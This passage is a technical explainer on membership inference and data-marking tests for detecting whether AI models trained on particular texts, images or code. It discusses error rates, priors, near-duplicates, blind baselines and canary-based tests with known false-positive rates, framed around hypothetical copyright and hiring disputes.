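where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The calculation is easier with odds. The likelihood ratio of a flag is TPR divided by FPR, here 20% / 1% = 20, so a flag is 20 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, which become 20 to 19, or 51%.

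| Prior | After a flag with a ratio of 20 (TPR 20%, FPR 1%) | After a flag with a ratio of 200 (TPR 20%, FPR 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 67% |
| 5% | 51% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.5% |

A negative result can also mean little. In the first example, the test did not flag 9,805 documents, and 400 of them were members. An unflagged document still has a 4.1% chance of being a member, compared with 5% before the test.

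*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) requires at least 95% of flagged items to be members when the prior probability of membership is 10%. To meet that requirement, a test must flag members at no less than 171 times the rate it flags non-members (a likelihood ratio of 171). A test that finds 20% of members would therefore need a false-positive rate below about 0.12%.

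LiRA can reach that level on models that fit their training data too closely, but Jebreel and Sánchez found that it often falls short on better-trained ones. They trained image classifiers with standard techniques against overfitting and set LiRA's thresholds on the comparison models, as an outsider would have to. On average, 91% of flagged images were members at a prior of 10%, and 67% were at a prior of 1%. When the classifiers also started from an existing model, as much commercial software does, the figure for the 10% prior fell to 71%. The priors were only partly responsible, because the real false-positive rates were also above their targets.

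In a dispute, the two sides will disagree about the prior. The novelist can point out that the provider's public summary mentions "acquired physical texts", and the provider can reply that it bought only a small share of the books in print. A tester has no special knowledge of the prior and should leave it to whoever decides the case. The tester's report should give the exact claim, the model version, the score and threshold, the source and number of non-members, and both error rates with the counts behind them. It should also include every test the tester ran, even those that found nothing.

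### Testing a whole collection

A rightsholder with many works, or a company with 2,000 minority records, can pool the evidence across them. Suppose members score higher than non-members by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The score is then nearly useless for a single passage, because it would rank a member above a non-member just 53% of the time. With 100 passages of each kind, a difference that large would still arise by chance about one time in four. With 1,000 of each, that falls to about one time in 80, if the passages are independent.

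*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a procedure for language models. An author supplies a suspect set, such as passages from a published book, and a validation set of similar passages that the provider can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The tester splits both sets in half, computes 52 scores on the first halves, and fits a linear model to learn which scores best separate suspect passages from validation passages. The tester then applies that model to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the two sets' average results differ by more than chance would explain. The null hypothesis is that the provider did not train on the suspect set.

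Maini and colleagues repeated the test with ten random splits and combined the ten p-values, the probabilities of seeing a difference at least that large by chance:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

This rule is strict, because ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.40. Even so, with 1,000 passages the test detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, a public text collection, at a threshold of p < 0.1. It also raised no false alarms in 20 comparisons between sets of unused text, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%, so a court would want many more comparisons.

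The method needs the model's loss and a validation set that matches the suspect set in everything except membership. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that the original data's producer may no longer be able to supply more of the same kind. The hiring company could use minority applicants' records as the validation set if it held some back at random before training.

A positive result would support the claim that the company trained on records from the set, but not that it trained on all 2,000. If the company had used only half, the average difference would be about half as large, and a test with enough records could still detect that difference.

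### The case for tests as an audit tool

Some researchers think regulators should use membership tests routinely. A group at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid calls its version the Membership Inference Test, or MINT, and first tried it on face recognition. In *Membership Inference Test*, Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2025) then tried it on object recognition. They cite the EU's AI legislation as a reason to develop such tools and argue that people should be able to find out whether a model was trained on their data.

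MINT depends on the model owner's cooperation. The auditor gets access to the model's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while processing an image, and to images that the owner did and did not use for training. The auditor then trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart by their activations, with a separate network for each class of object, such as horses or airplanes. Because the auditor studies the real model directly, there is no need to train comparison models as in LiRA. On three public collections totaling more than 170,000 images, the tests were right about 70 to 80% of the time.

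These figures come from equal numbers of members and non-members. If a test correctly classified 80% of members and 80% of non-members, its likelihood ratio would be 4. With a prior of 5%, only 17% of the images it flagged would be members. The conditions also favoured the test, because two of the three classifiers were more accurate on their training images than on new ones, by 12 and 26 percentage points. Jebreel and colleagues consider a model overfitted when this gap exceeds 10 points.

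The access MINT requires also limits what it adds. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes an audit mode, in which the tester knows which items were members and can tune the test on them, from an attack mode, in which the tester lacks this knowledge. MINT works in audit mode. It is most useful when an authority has only part of the training set and suspects that the provider also used other data. Searching that part can't settle the matter, but the authority could train the test on it and then apply the test to the disputed images. The authority would have to verify that part independently, because the provider could skew the test by mislabelling examples.

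## Finding out how a membership test can be wrong

The false-positive rate in a tester's report is measured on items other than the one in dispute. The novelist's expert measured a rate of 1% on 1,000 comparison passages. That rate applies to the novelist's own passages only if they resemble the comparison passages in everything that affects the score, including how many similar texts the provider trained on. They often don't, and the real rate can then be many times higher than the reported one.

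### Why an outsider can't measure the false-positive rate

To accuse a provider, the novelist has to show that the model's behaviour on her book would be very unlikely if the provider had left the book out of the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) define this "left out" case precisely in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. In their setup, a provider collects a dataset D that includes the book, then flips a coin to decide whether to train on all of D or on D without the book. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test would classify the book as a member when the model was trained on D without it.

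Here the book stays the same and the model varies. To estimate the rate, the expert would have to train many models on D without the book and count how many give the book a high score. If 300 such models produced no false positive, the expert could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. Researchers can do this with small models and public data. An outsider can't do it with a leading commercial model, because they don't know what else is in D or how the provider trained the model, and couldn't afford the training anyway.

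Testers usually keep the model fixed and vary the text instead. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can mislead. Suppose that a model trained without the book is equally likely to have a loss of 0 or 1 on it, depending on chance events in training, but always has a loss of 1 on every other unused text. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly flag the book half the time, but its false-positive rate measured on the other texts would be zero.

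Even a tester who accepts this substitute needs texts that the provider can't have used but that otherwise resemble the disputed one. Texts published after the provider stopped collecting data are easy to find, but they mention newer events and products, so the model may predict them less well for reasons unrelated to membership. Meeus and colleagues reduced this difference by comparing scientific papers from the last month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after it. Zhang and colleagues object that this only helps people whose work appeared shortly before the cutoff. The comparison can also miss real use of a source. If the provider copied the site a year before the cutoff, the site's older papers are members, but none of the papers being compared are.

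In the EU, providers now state in the public summary when they last collected data, which should make it easier to find texts that are certainly non-members. The summary doesn't include when they copied a particular site.

The novelist could instead compare her published book with drafts she never released, as Maini and colleagues suggest. But the published version is usually more polished, and a model may predict it better for that reason alone. Publication also leads other people to write about the book online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the books would still predict the published text better than a version with the other name, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. Likewise, a model that can summarise a novel may have learned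 the plot from reviews.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these tests can't give convincing evidence about commercial models. They are right that nobody should present a figure such as 1% as the chance of a false accusation against such a model. A high score can still be a reason to ask the provider for its records, even without a reliable error rate. Owners of unpublished works can also avoid the problem by adding randomly chosen markers to them before release.

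The argument is much weaker for a small model whose data an authority can inspect. If the hiring company's training run takes several hours, an authority could repeat it a few hundred times without the disputed records and see how often those records still score high. This would be expensive, but it could help if the records exist and nobody can prove that the company used them to train the model on sale.

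### Separating members from non-members without the model

Some of the best published results came from tests that may have detected a text's age or style instead of its membership. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight collections of members and non-members that researchers had used to evaluate tests. They tried to separate the two groups using only the texts or image captions, without querying any model. If the groups had differed only in membership, they could have done no better than guessing. They did better than the best published test on all eight collections.

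The largest gap was on WikiMIA, where the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later. At a false-positive rate of 5%, looking for dates in the text identified 52.3% of the members and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%, whereas the best test that queried a language model identified 43.2%.

| Collection | Measure | Best published test | Text or captions alone |
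|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier papers against one later month | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
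| Scientific papers, one month against the next | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Shi and colleagues found that GPT-3 had probably trained on most of 100 copyrighted books. They also created BookMIA, whose non-members are books first published in or after 2023. Das and colleagues could still separate BookMIA's members from its non-members fairly well using word counts (AUC 80.3%), even when no author appeared in both the data for building the classifier and the data for checking it. If the score of Shi and colleagues also partly reflects the age of a book's language, it would flag many older books as training data whether or not OpenAI had used them. Their conclusion about GPT-3 may be correct, but the test is weaker evidence for it than it first appeared.

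Other researchers noticed the problem with dates at about the same time. According to Das and colleagues, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported that tests on a family of open models improved as the date gap between members and non-members grew. The comparison of papers from adjacent months was meant to remove that gap.

The attempt mostly succeeded, and little of the tests' apparent power remained. The best test identified 2.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, so a flag was 2.5 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. With a prior of 5%, a flagged paper would have about a 12% chance of being a member. Even this small advantage may not come from the model, because a search for certain words did slightly better. Vocabulary can change within a month, and papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely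 as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to a computer vision conference.

Later experiments with better-matched groups have found some real signal. For example, the best tests averaged 68% on the OLMo 2 models. Das and colleagues recommend evaluating tests on models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training.

The novelist's expert can use the same check in an actual dispute. The expert trains a simple word-counting classifier on most of the disputed and comparison passages and tests it on the rest. If the classifier can distinguish the disputed passages from the comparison passages, the comparison passages are a poor basis for the threshold. The check doesn't require access to the provider's model, so the provider's expert can repeat it.

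### Near-duplicates in the training data

A membership test can give a false positive if the provider trained on a near-duplicate of the disputed text, even when the tester's comparison texts match the disputed one in date, subject and style. A near-duplicate is a text or image almost the same as another, such as a news agency's article that a local newspaper reprints with a new first sentence.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagined an auditor who presents a positive result to a judge. The accused company responds by running the same test on similar records it never trained on and showing that the test flags many of those too.

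*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how large this error can be. It distinguishes four cases, in which the provider trained on only the exact item, only a near-duplicate, both, or neither. An ordinary test compares only the first case with the last, so it gives no information about a provider that trained on a near-duplicate but not on the item.

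For their main experiment, they collected 200 news articles that had near-duplicates and 100 that had none. They measured the similarity of two passages as the share of all their five-token sequences that occurred in both. Nearly all of the 200 articles had a near-duplicate with a share of at least 50%. They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, 128 times. They included the near-duplicates in half of the runs, and in every run they chose at random whether to include each article itself.

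Liu and colleagues used LiRA with a separate threshold for each article, set to give a nominal, or target, false-positive rate of 1%. Without near-duplicates in the training data, the test worked almost perfectly, and a flag was about 62 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. When the training data contained an article's near-duplicates but not the article itself, the same test flagged 99.70% of these non-members. A flag was then equally likely for members and non-members, so it gave no evidence of whether the exact article was in the training data.

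The false-positive rate for articles without near-duplicates stayed close to the intended rate, so the thresholds were not simply too low. Setting them more carefully, with a separate threshold for each article, gave a higher false-positive rate than the 61.01% from a single threshold for all articles.

A second experiment used passages from Wikipedia and the older model GPT-2. At the same nominal rate of 1%, near-duplicates raised the share of wrongly flagged non-members from 1.40% to 81.00%. The effect ranged from about 28% to 85% across training set-ups, but even the lowest figure would make a reported rate of 1% badly misleading.

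Other scores had the same problem. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, Min-K% wrongly flagged 97% of the articles with near-duplicates, and EZ-MIA, a recent test that needs no comparison models, flagged 63%. On a different model, fine-tuned with a method that changes few parameters, the rate was 37% for the articles whose near-duplicates were less similar.

Many providers remove near-duplicates before training, but their filters only catch text above a chosen similarity threshold. Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates with a similarity of 80% or more and retrained the model. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the test still flagged 92% of non-members whose closest remaining near-duplicate was 50 to 70% similar, and 99% of those whose closest was 70 to 80% similar. A provider's statement that it deduplicated its data therefore doesn't rule out this error.

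When Liu and colleagues replaced the near-duplicates with versions that had the same meaning but shared almost no five-token sequences with the originals, the test's false-positive rate fell sharply to 10%, against a nominal 5%. The error in this experiment therefore came mainly from shared wording. Reviews and summaries of the novelist's book may thus cause fewer false positives than long quotations or pirated copies. This may depend on how intensively the provider trained the model, because reworded texts also shifted the scores in another experiment that repeated the training data several times.

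#### How much the error rate changes

The real false-positive rate depends on how many non-members have a near-duplicate in the training data. If that share is s, and the test has the error rates from the news experiment, the rate is

(1 − s) · 1% + s · 99.7%

With s = 10%, this gives 0.9% + 9.97%, or about 10.9%. Even with s = 1%, the result is about 2%, twice the nominal rate. A share near 10% is plausible for news. Liu and colleagues found 1,726 groups of near-duplicates among 40,000 news passages. If each group had at least two passages, about 9% of the passages had a near-duplicate in that sample alone.

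Near-duplicates in the training data can greatly reduce the chance that a flagged document is a member. The earlier test found 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, so with a prior of 5%, a flagged document had a 51% chance of being a member. Suppose that 10% of both members and non-members have near-duplicates in the training data, and that the test flags 99.7% of those documents. It then flags about 28% of members and 10.9% of non-members, and a flagged document has only about a 12% chance of being a member.

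A tester could set the threshold using models that trained on near-duplicates, but then the test misses most members. The table shows how often a loss-based test flagged an article with each kind of threshold when the target false-positive rate was 5%.

| What the model trained on | Threshold set without near-duplicates | Threshold set with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the article nor a near-duplicate | 5% | Under 5% |
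| A near-duplicate only | 88% | 5% |
| The article only | 34% | 0% |
| Both | 99% | 17% |

The stricter threshold also requires the tester to know which near-duplicates the provider had. Liu and colleagues tested this on articles with eight near-duplicates each. The false-positive rate was 70% when the tester's comparison models included only one of the eight. It fell to 19% with two and to 6%, close to the target, with four. On the open web, a tester can rarely know whether a search has found half of the copies.

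#### What a positive result still supports

The same experiments show that a test can reliably detect whether a model trained on some version of a text. When the exact article was absent from training, the score distinguished models trained on a near-duplicate from those that weren't, with an AUC of 0.98. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a positive result as evidence that the model trained on the article or a near-duplicate. They advise testers who can't rule out near-duplicates to give no verdict on the exact article and to rely on other records, such as signed lists of the training data.

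This weaker conclusion may be all the novelist needs, since a pirated copy with a few scanning errors still contains her book. It is less useful to a news agency whose article appeared in 50 newspapers, because the provider may have a licence from one of them. The agency would then need to know which copy the provider used.

The effect of near-duplicates also depends on the type of model. A language model that had trained on near-duplicates still behaved measurably differently if it had also trained on the exact article (AUC 0.75). Almost none of this difference remained in classifiers, and for image classifiers the AUC was 0.52, close to guessing. Liu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on the same news texts for two tasks, with reworded versions of each text in the data. The AUC was 1.00 when the model learned to predict the next word and 0.53 when it learned to sort articles into categories.

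A CV-sorter is a classifier, so this could affect the hiring company's claim that it trained on 2,000 minority records. The same person may have applied twice with nearly the same CV, and a test might flag both applications although the company trained on only one. That error would favour the company. But none of these experiments used job applications, and two people's CVs may be less alike than two versions of a news article.

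In the news and Wikipedia experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on small collections, which made the exact texts unusually easy to detect. The 99.70% figure may not hold for texts that appeared only once among the trillions of tokens used to train a leading model. A near-duplicate would probably give a weaker signal there, but so would the exact article, and popular texts may have many more copies.

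### Why tests miss members

Membership tests largely fail on data from the first round of training because the model typically sees each text only once, as Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*.

The experiments by Hayes and colleagues are the best evidence of what a well-funded tester could achieve. The tester knew the exact training procedure, which no outsider does with a commercial model, and still ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly under typical training conditions. The figure reached 75% for a 140-million-parameter model that saw each text once but trained on far fewer texts than is usual for its size. In another experiment, that model trained on the usual number of texts, and half of the texts scored were members. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members. With a prior of 5% instead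 of 50%, the same scores would have meant about a 12% chance of membership.

Repeated training on the same data mainly improves the test's average performance. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model of that size rose from 0.573 to 0.797. But at very low false-positive rates, the test sometimes found fewer members after several passes than after one. The higher AUC would therefore not necessarily help someone who needs strong evidence about one book.

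The result also depends on when the model was trained on the text. Texts used late in training were easier to detect, and in many cases longer texts were too. If a provider trained on the novel in the first week of a run that lasted months, the test may find nothing, though it might have flagged the same book near the end. The novelist can't know the order in which texts were used, but the provider could find it in its training log, if it kept one.

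These results come from models of up to 1 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. When Hayes and colleagues kept the number of texts fixed, the test worked better on larger models, but its performance showed no steady trend with model size when they increased the data along with the model, as developers normally do. So it is hard to predict from these experiments how well the test would work on a much larger model.

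The photographer has a similar problem with image generators. Some pictures, such as a plain sky, are easy for any model to reconstruct, so a simple picture that wasn't used in training can have a lower loss than a complex one that was. Joseph and Hoshen found that the losses of members and non-members overlapped by 45% even at the noise level that separated them best. They reduced the problem by comparing each picture's loss with its losses at nearby noise levels in the same model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method found 62.3% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a simple and widely used collection, but only 12.3% and 9.6% in two others. A photographer who knows only the first figure could easily overestimate how strongly a negative result suggests that a picture wasn't used.

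A rightsholder also can't check a positive result by asking the model to reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the 713 correctly identified members with meaningful probability. The easiest one to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### When tests disagree about the same item

Two tests with similar error rates may find different members. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, ran LiRA and two other tests on the same image classifier at the same false-positive rate, and the sets of members found had little overlap. The researchers also ran an older test three times with the same data but different random numbers for training its comparison models. Many of the members found in one run were missing from another.

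In a dispute, the novelist's expert and the provider's expert could therefore each choose a respected test, run it correctly and get opposite results. A dishonest expert could run one test repeatedly and report only the most convenient result. Wang and colleagues suggest combining several tests and several runs of each. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, this found five times as many members as the best single test. The combination needs its own threshold, because counting an item as a member whenever any test flags it also accumulates the false positives from every test.

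Repeating the test deals only with chance in the tester's own work. Chance also affects the provider's training, for example through the order of the data, and the tester can't repeat that training. Hayes and colleagues found that many members each had close to a 50% chance of being classified correctly by LiRA, so retraining the model with the data in a different order could reverse the result. Jebreel and Sánchez found the same kind of instability in image classifiers. Even with a threshold so strict that no run produced a false positive, the members that LiRA identified changed from one training run to the next, and new ones kept appearing with additional runs.

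The model may have learned at least as much from an item the test misses as from one it flags. If a test flags 300 of the hiring company's 2,000 minority records, the auditor shouldn't assume that the company used only those 300, or that they influenced the software more than the others. The test might flag a largely different 300 on another version of the model trained on the same 2,000 records.

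### Auditors who have no similar data

LiRA's comparison models must be trained on data like the provider's, which the auditor sometimes can't legally hold. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a developer trained on child sexual abuse material. The law severely restricts who may hold this material, so the auditor can't train comparison models on it.

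They simulated this with harmless pictures in 20 categories, leaving one category at a time out of the auditor's data and testing pictures from that category. LiRA found 1.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, hardly better than flagging pictures at random. A comparison model trained without a category gives it almost no probability, so any higher probability from the tested model looks like a sign of membership, even for pictures the tested model never trained on.

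Another method, quantile regression, trains one small model to predict, for each picture, the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. This model can apply what it learned from other categories to the missing one. At the same false-positive rate, the method found almost three times as many members, but still only 3.8% of them. Thaker and colleagues also tested a text classifier, where quantile regression found six times as many members as the tests with comparison models.

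An auditor of the hiring company could have a similar problem, because Article 4a restricts access to records of applicants' ethnic origin. Without those records, the auditor's comparison models might represent minority applicants poorly, and the test might be less accurate for them. Thaker and colleagues removed a whole label in their experiment. The loss of accuracy here would probably be smaller, because minority applicants have the same labels, "invite" and "reject", as everyone else.

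A membership test can also fail because the tester knows too little about the population the training data came from, even if the model reveals information about that data. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple settings, any successful test needs many more samples from the population than the model trained on. The proof concerns the estimation of averages, not language models.

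### Deliberate interference

Ertan and colleagues found that tests are worse at detecting a text when the developer trains on a reworded version of it. Mangaokar and colleagues found that text planted in the training data can flip a test's result in either direction. Anyone who relies on a result should therefore ask who could have influenced the training data and who benefits from the answer.

### Symptoms of an unreliable result

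A reader of a test report can look for most of these problems without repeating the test:

- A classifier that sees only the texts separates the disputed items from the comparison items about as well as the membership test does. The test may be measuring date, topic or style. If the report doesn't mention such a check, ask for one.
- The tester had no unused data from the same source. Ask where the comparison items came from, when their authors wrote them, and how the tester knows that the provider didn't use them.
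- Copies of the item, or long quotations from it, exist elsewhere on the web. A positive result then supports only the claim that the provider used the item or a near-duplicate, unless the tester can show that no copy was in the training data.
- The report doesn't state the threshold, or doesn't state when the tester chose it. Without it, nobody can work out the false-positive rate or tell whether the tester adjusted the threshold after seeing the result.
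- The result comes from one run of one test. Ask for repeated runs with different random numbers.

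## Using tests whose false-positive rate is known

Outsiders can't measure an ordinary test's false-positive rate because they lack items that match the disputed one in everything except membership. An owner who has not yet published a work can create such items by preparing several versions that differ in one small detail, publishing one at random and keeping the rest secret. The secret versions have the same date, subject and style as the published one, and no provider can have trained on them.

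### Drawing a marker at random

Suppose the novelist is about to publish a second novel, in which a character stays at a hotel with an invented name. She lists 1,000 suitable names, draws one at random and prints it. Researchers call such a random marker a canary. When a new model comes out, she computes its loss on the passage with each of the 1,000 names and ranks the names from the lowest loss to the highest.

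If the provider trained on the novel, the printed name should be near the top. If it didn't, some name still comes first, perhaps because it sounds the most natural. But the novelist's draw had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that name. The same is true of every other place in the ranking, so with m versions

Pr(published version ranks in the top k, if the provider did not use it) = k/m

First place among 1,000 therefore has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a place in the top ten has a rate of 1%.

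The novelist's draw supplies the randomness, so she doesn't have to train comparison models or know what else the provider used. She can also choose almost any score, because a poor one makes the test miss more members but can't raise the false-positive rate. Near-duplicates without the marker, such as an early draft that doesn't name the hotel, don't raise that rate either. They may lower the model's loss on the passage, but they give the printed name no advantage over the other 999.

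A single marker often leaves too faint a trace, so owners mark many items and combine the results. Suppose a news agency writes two versions of each of 20 articles and flips a coin each time to decide which to publish. If the provider used none of them, the published version has an even chance of getting the lower loss. If it gets the lower loss for 17 of the 20 articles, then

p = [C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013

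where C(20,17) is the number of ways to choose 17 articles out of 20. A provider that had used none of the articles would get a result at least this extreme about once in 776 tests.

### What the guarantee depends on

The owner has to choose at random, and the provider has to be able to check that she did. Otherwise, a novelist could print the most natural name and claim to have drawn it, or invent 999 clumsy alternatives after the dispute began. She can prevent both suspicions by publishing a hash of her numbered list before the book comes out and letting an outside event, such as a lottery draw, pick the number.

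She must also keep the alternatives secret. If they leak and the provider trains on them too, the printed name loses its advantage over them. If the provider learns which detail is the marker, it can delete that detail. In both cases the test may miss real use of the book.

The published version of each document should be drawn independently at random. STAMP, a method from 2025, publishes one paraphrase of each document and keeps several others private, but it uses a single secret key to generate all the published ones. If that key happens to produce slightly more predictable text, it shifts the results for all the documents in the same direction, and a statistical test that treats the documents as independent can wrongly indicate that a model trained on them. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) tested STAMP with 1,000 random sets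 of keys on models that had not trained on the data. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, it gave false positives in up to 15.8% of trials.

The guarantee covers one planned test. If the novelist tests 50 models at a rate of 5%, she should expect two or three false positives even if none of the models was trained on her book. She can correct for this by dividing the rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% for each model. Providers face the same problem, since if 1,000 publishers each test an innocent provider at 5%, about 50 will accuse it falsely.

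An owner who checks the count after every article and stops when it looks good also raises the error rate, unless the test allows for repeated checking. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) presents a test that does. After each comparison, it calculates a range for the final count, wide enough that all the ranges are very likely to contain that count. The owner may stop once the bottom of the range reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

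Strictly, the null hypothesis is that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on which version the owner drew. Rejecting it shows that the published version reached the model, possibly through a reader's quotation or a licensed copy. A chatbot that searches the web could find that version while answering, so the tester has to turn search off. The news agency could narrow down the route by giving each of the 50 newspapers that print its article a separately drawn version.

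Marking a text guarantees a known false-positive rate only if the test takes into account the random choice of which version was published. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025) publish marked paraphrases, but they compare the suspect model's scores with those of another model instead of with unpublished versions. They detected all four of their marked collections after a small model had trained on 5 billion more tokens, although each collection made up only about 0.001 to 0.003% of that text. However, two models' scores can differ for reasons unrelated to membership. Before that training, the test already gave a p-value of 0.003 for one collection and, when they picked the paraphrases at random, 0.00002 for another, which would have passed their own strict threshold of 0.0001. A small p-value from such a test is therefore not the probability of a false accusation.

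### How much marked data detection takes

The draw fixes the false-positive rate, but only experiments can show how often a test detects real use.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, 2024) tested the idea on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted meaningless computer-generated sequences, or traps, into 7,500 public-domain books and compared them with sequences generated the same way but left out. Two ordinary tests on unmarked books did little better than guessing (AUC 0.51 and 0.52). The table shows how well the best score separated the traps from the unused sequences.

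| Length of the trap | Repeated 100 times in a book | Repeated 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even the best result is modest for a single book. At an AUC of 0.75, a trap ranks above an unused sequence about three times in four, so it would rarely come first among 1,000. An owner of 20 such books who compared one trap with one unused sequence for each could expect the trap to rank higher in about 15, which gives p = 0.02. Repeating a 100-token trap 1,000 times also adds as much text as the average book in the experiment contained. Traps made of less predictable text worked better, with an AUC of about 0.8, but novelists would not print such text in their books.

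Huang, Gong and Reiter worked mainly with image classifiers. They made two versions of each picture by adding a faint pattern to one and subtracting it from the other, then released one version at random. No pixel changed by more than 10 of its 256 brightness levels. When 10% of a classifier's training images were marked, the test detected their use in all 20 trials on each of three collections, and it gave no false positives when the classifier had not been trained on them. With 1% of the images marked and the least access to the model, it succeeded in all 20 trials on one collection but only 8 on another.

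A photographer's share of a large collection is usually far smaller than that. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) repeated the test with 0.1% of the data marked and found that it succeeded only 20% of the time. The success rate fell to 5% when the classifier gave only its chosen label, without probabilities.

Giving each mark more possible versions makes better use of a small amount of data. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) marks software by renaming variables, the names a programmer gives to stored values. For each chosen variable, another language model supplies 100 names with similar probabilities, and the owner publishes one at random. There is about one mark per 100 lines, and the program works as before. The tester ranks each published name among the 100 candidates and adds up the ranks.

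If the provider didn't use the code, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely, and the average is 50.5. For a project with 30 marks, the expected sum is 1,515. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the tester can report use only if the sum is about 1,255 or lower. That is an average rank of about 42, so a slight but consistent shift toward lower ranks is enough to report use.

Qu and colleagues marked 1% of the projects in a large collection and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole collection twice.

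| Method | Projects found at a 5% false-positive rate | At 1% |
|---|---|---|
| RepoMark, 100 versions per mark | 92% | 85% |
| Two versions per mark, with the test by Huang, Gong and Reiter | 54% | 39% |
| Best ordinary membership test | 19% | 9% |

The researchers could set the ordinary membership test's false-positive rates only because they knew which projects were in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 5%, RepoMark detected 74% of projects with ten files and all projects with 50 or more.

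The stricter threshold misses a few more member projects but makes each finding much more convincing. If 5% of the tested projects were members, about 49% of those flagged at a 5% false-positive rate would be members, compared with about 82% at a 1% rate. Both figures depend on the assumed 5% prior, so the prior has to be considered even when the false-positive rate is guaranteed.

These tests need the model's token probabilities, or at least its answers about the owner's items. The 2026 method by Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang needs only text that the model writes freely. The owner draws 250 secret pairs of fairly common words and has a language model edit the dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. For example, the edits added "people" and "planet" to an exam question about protecting animal habitats. The tester later asks the suspect model to write thousands of new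 questions and checks which pairs of words occur together unusually often.

Suppose this happens with 5% of all possible pairs. Because the owner drew the 250 secret pairs at random, it would happen with about 12 or 13 of them on average if the model had not been trained on the dataset. The probability of it happening with 25 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang marked sets of 1,000 exam questions and fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on them. They detected the marks in 58 of 60 runs at a false-positive rate of 5%, using 20,000 generated questions per test. *Leave No TRACE* (2025), an earlier method that also needs only text, succeeded in 36 runs. That paper reports that its marks remain detectable after further training on a lot of unmarked text.

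Mixing in other data weakened the word-pair signal. The typical result was still significant for all four models when marked questions made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning text, but for only two of them at 0.7%. A novel of 100,000 tokens makes up 0.000001% of a 10-trillion-token training set, so this method is much better suited to a specialised fine-tuning dataset than to one book in pre-training.

Some published detection rates may also be higher than an owner who acts alone can expect. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that adding more canaries to fine-tuning data can sharply increase how much a model memorises, which makes it hard to generalise from canaries to ordinary records. This affects how often the tests succeed, but not their false-positive rate.

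### Filtering, deduplication and rewriting

A provider that filters or rewrites its data can make a marked-data test miss real use, but it can't make a properly randomised test produce more false positives. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the data wasn't used, especially if the provider knows about the marks.

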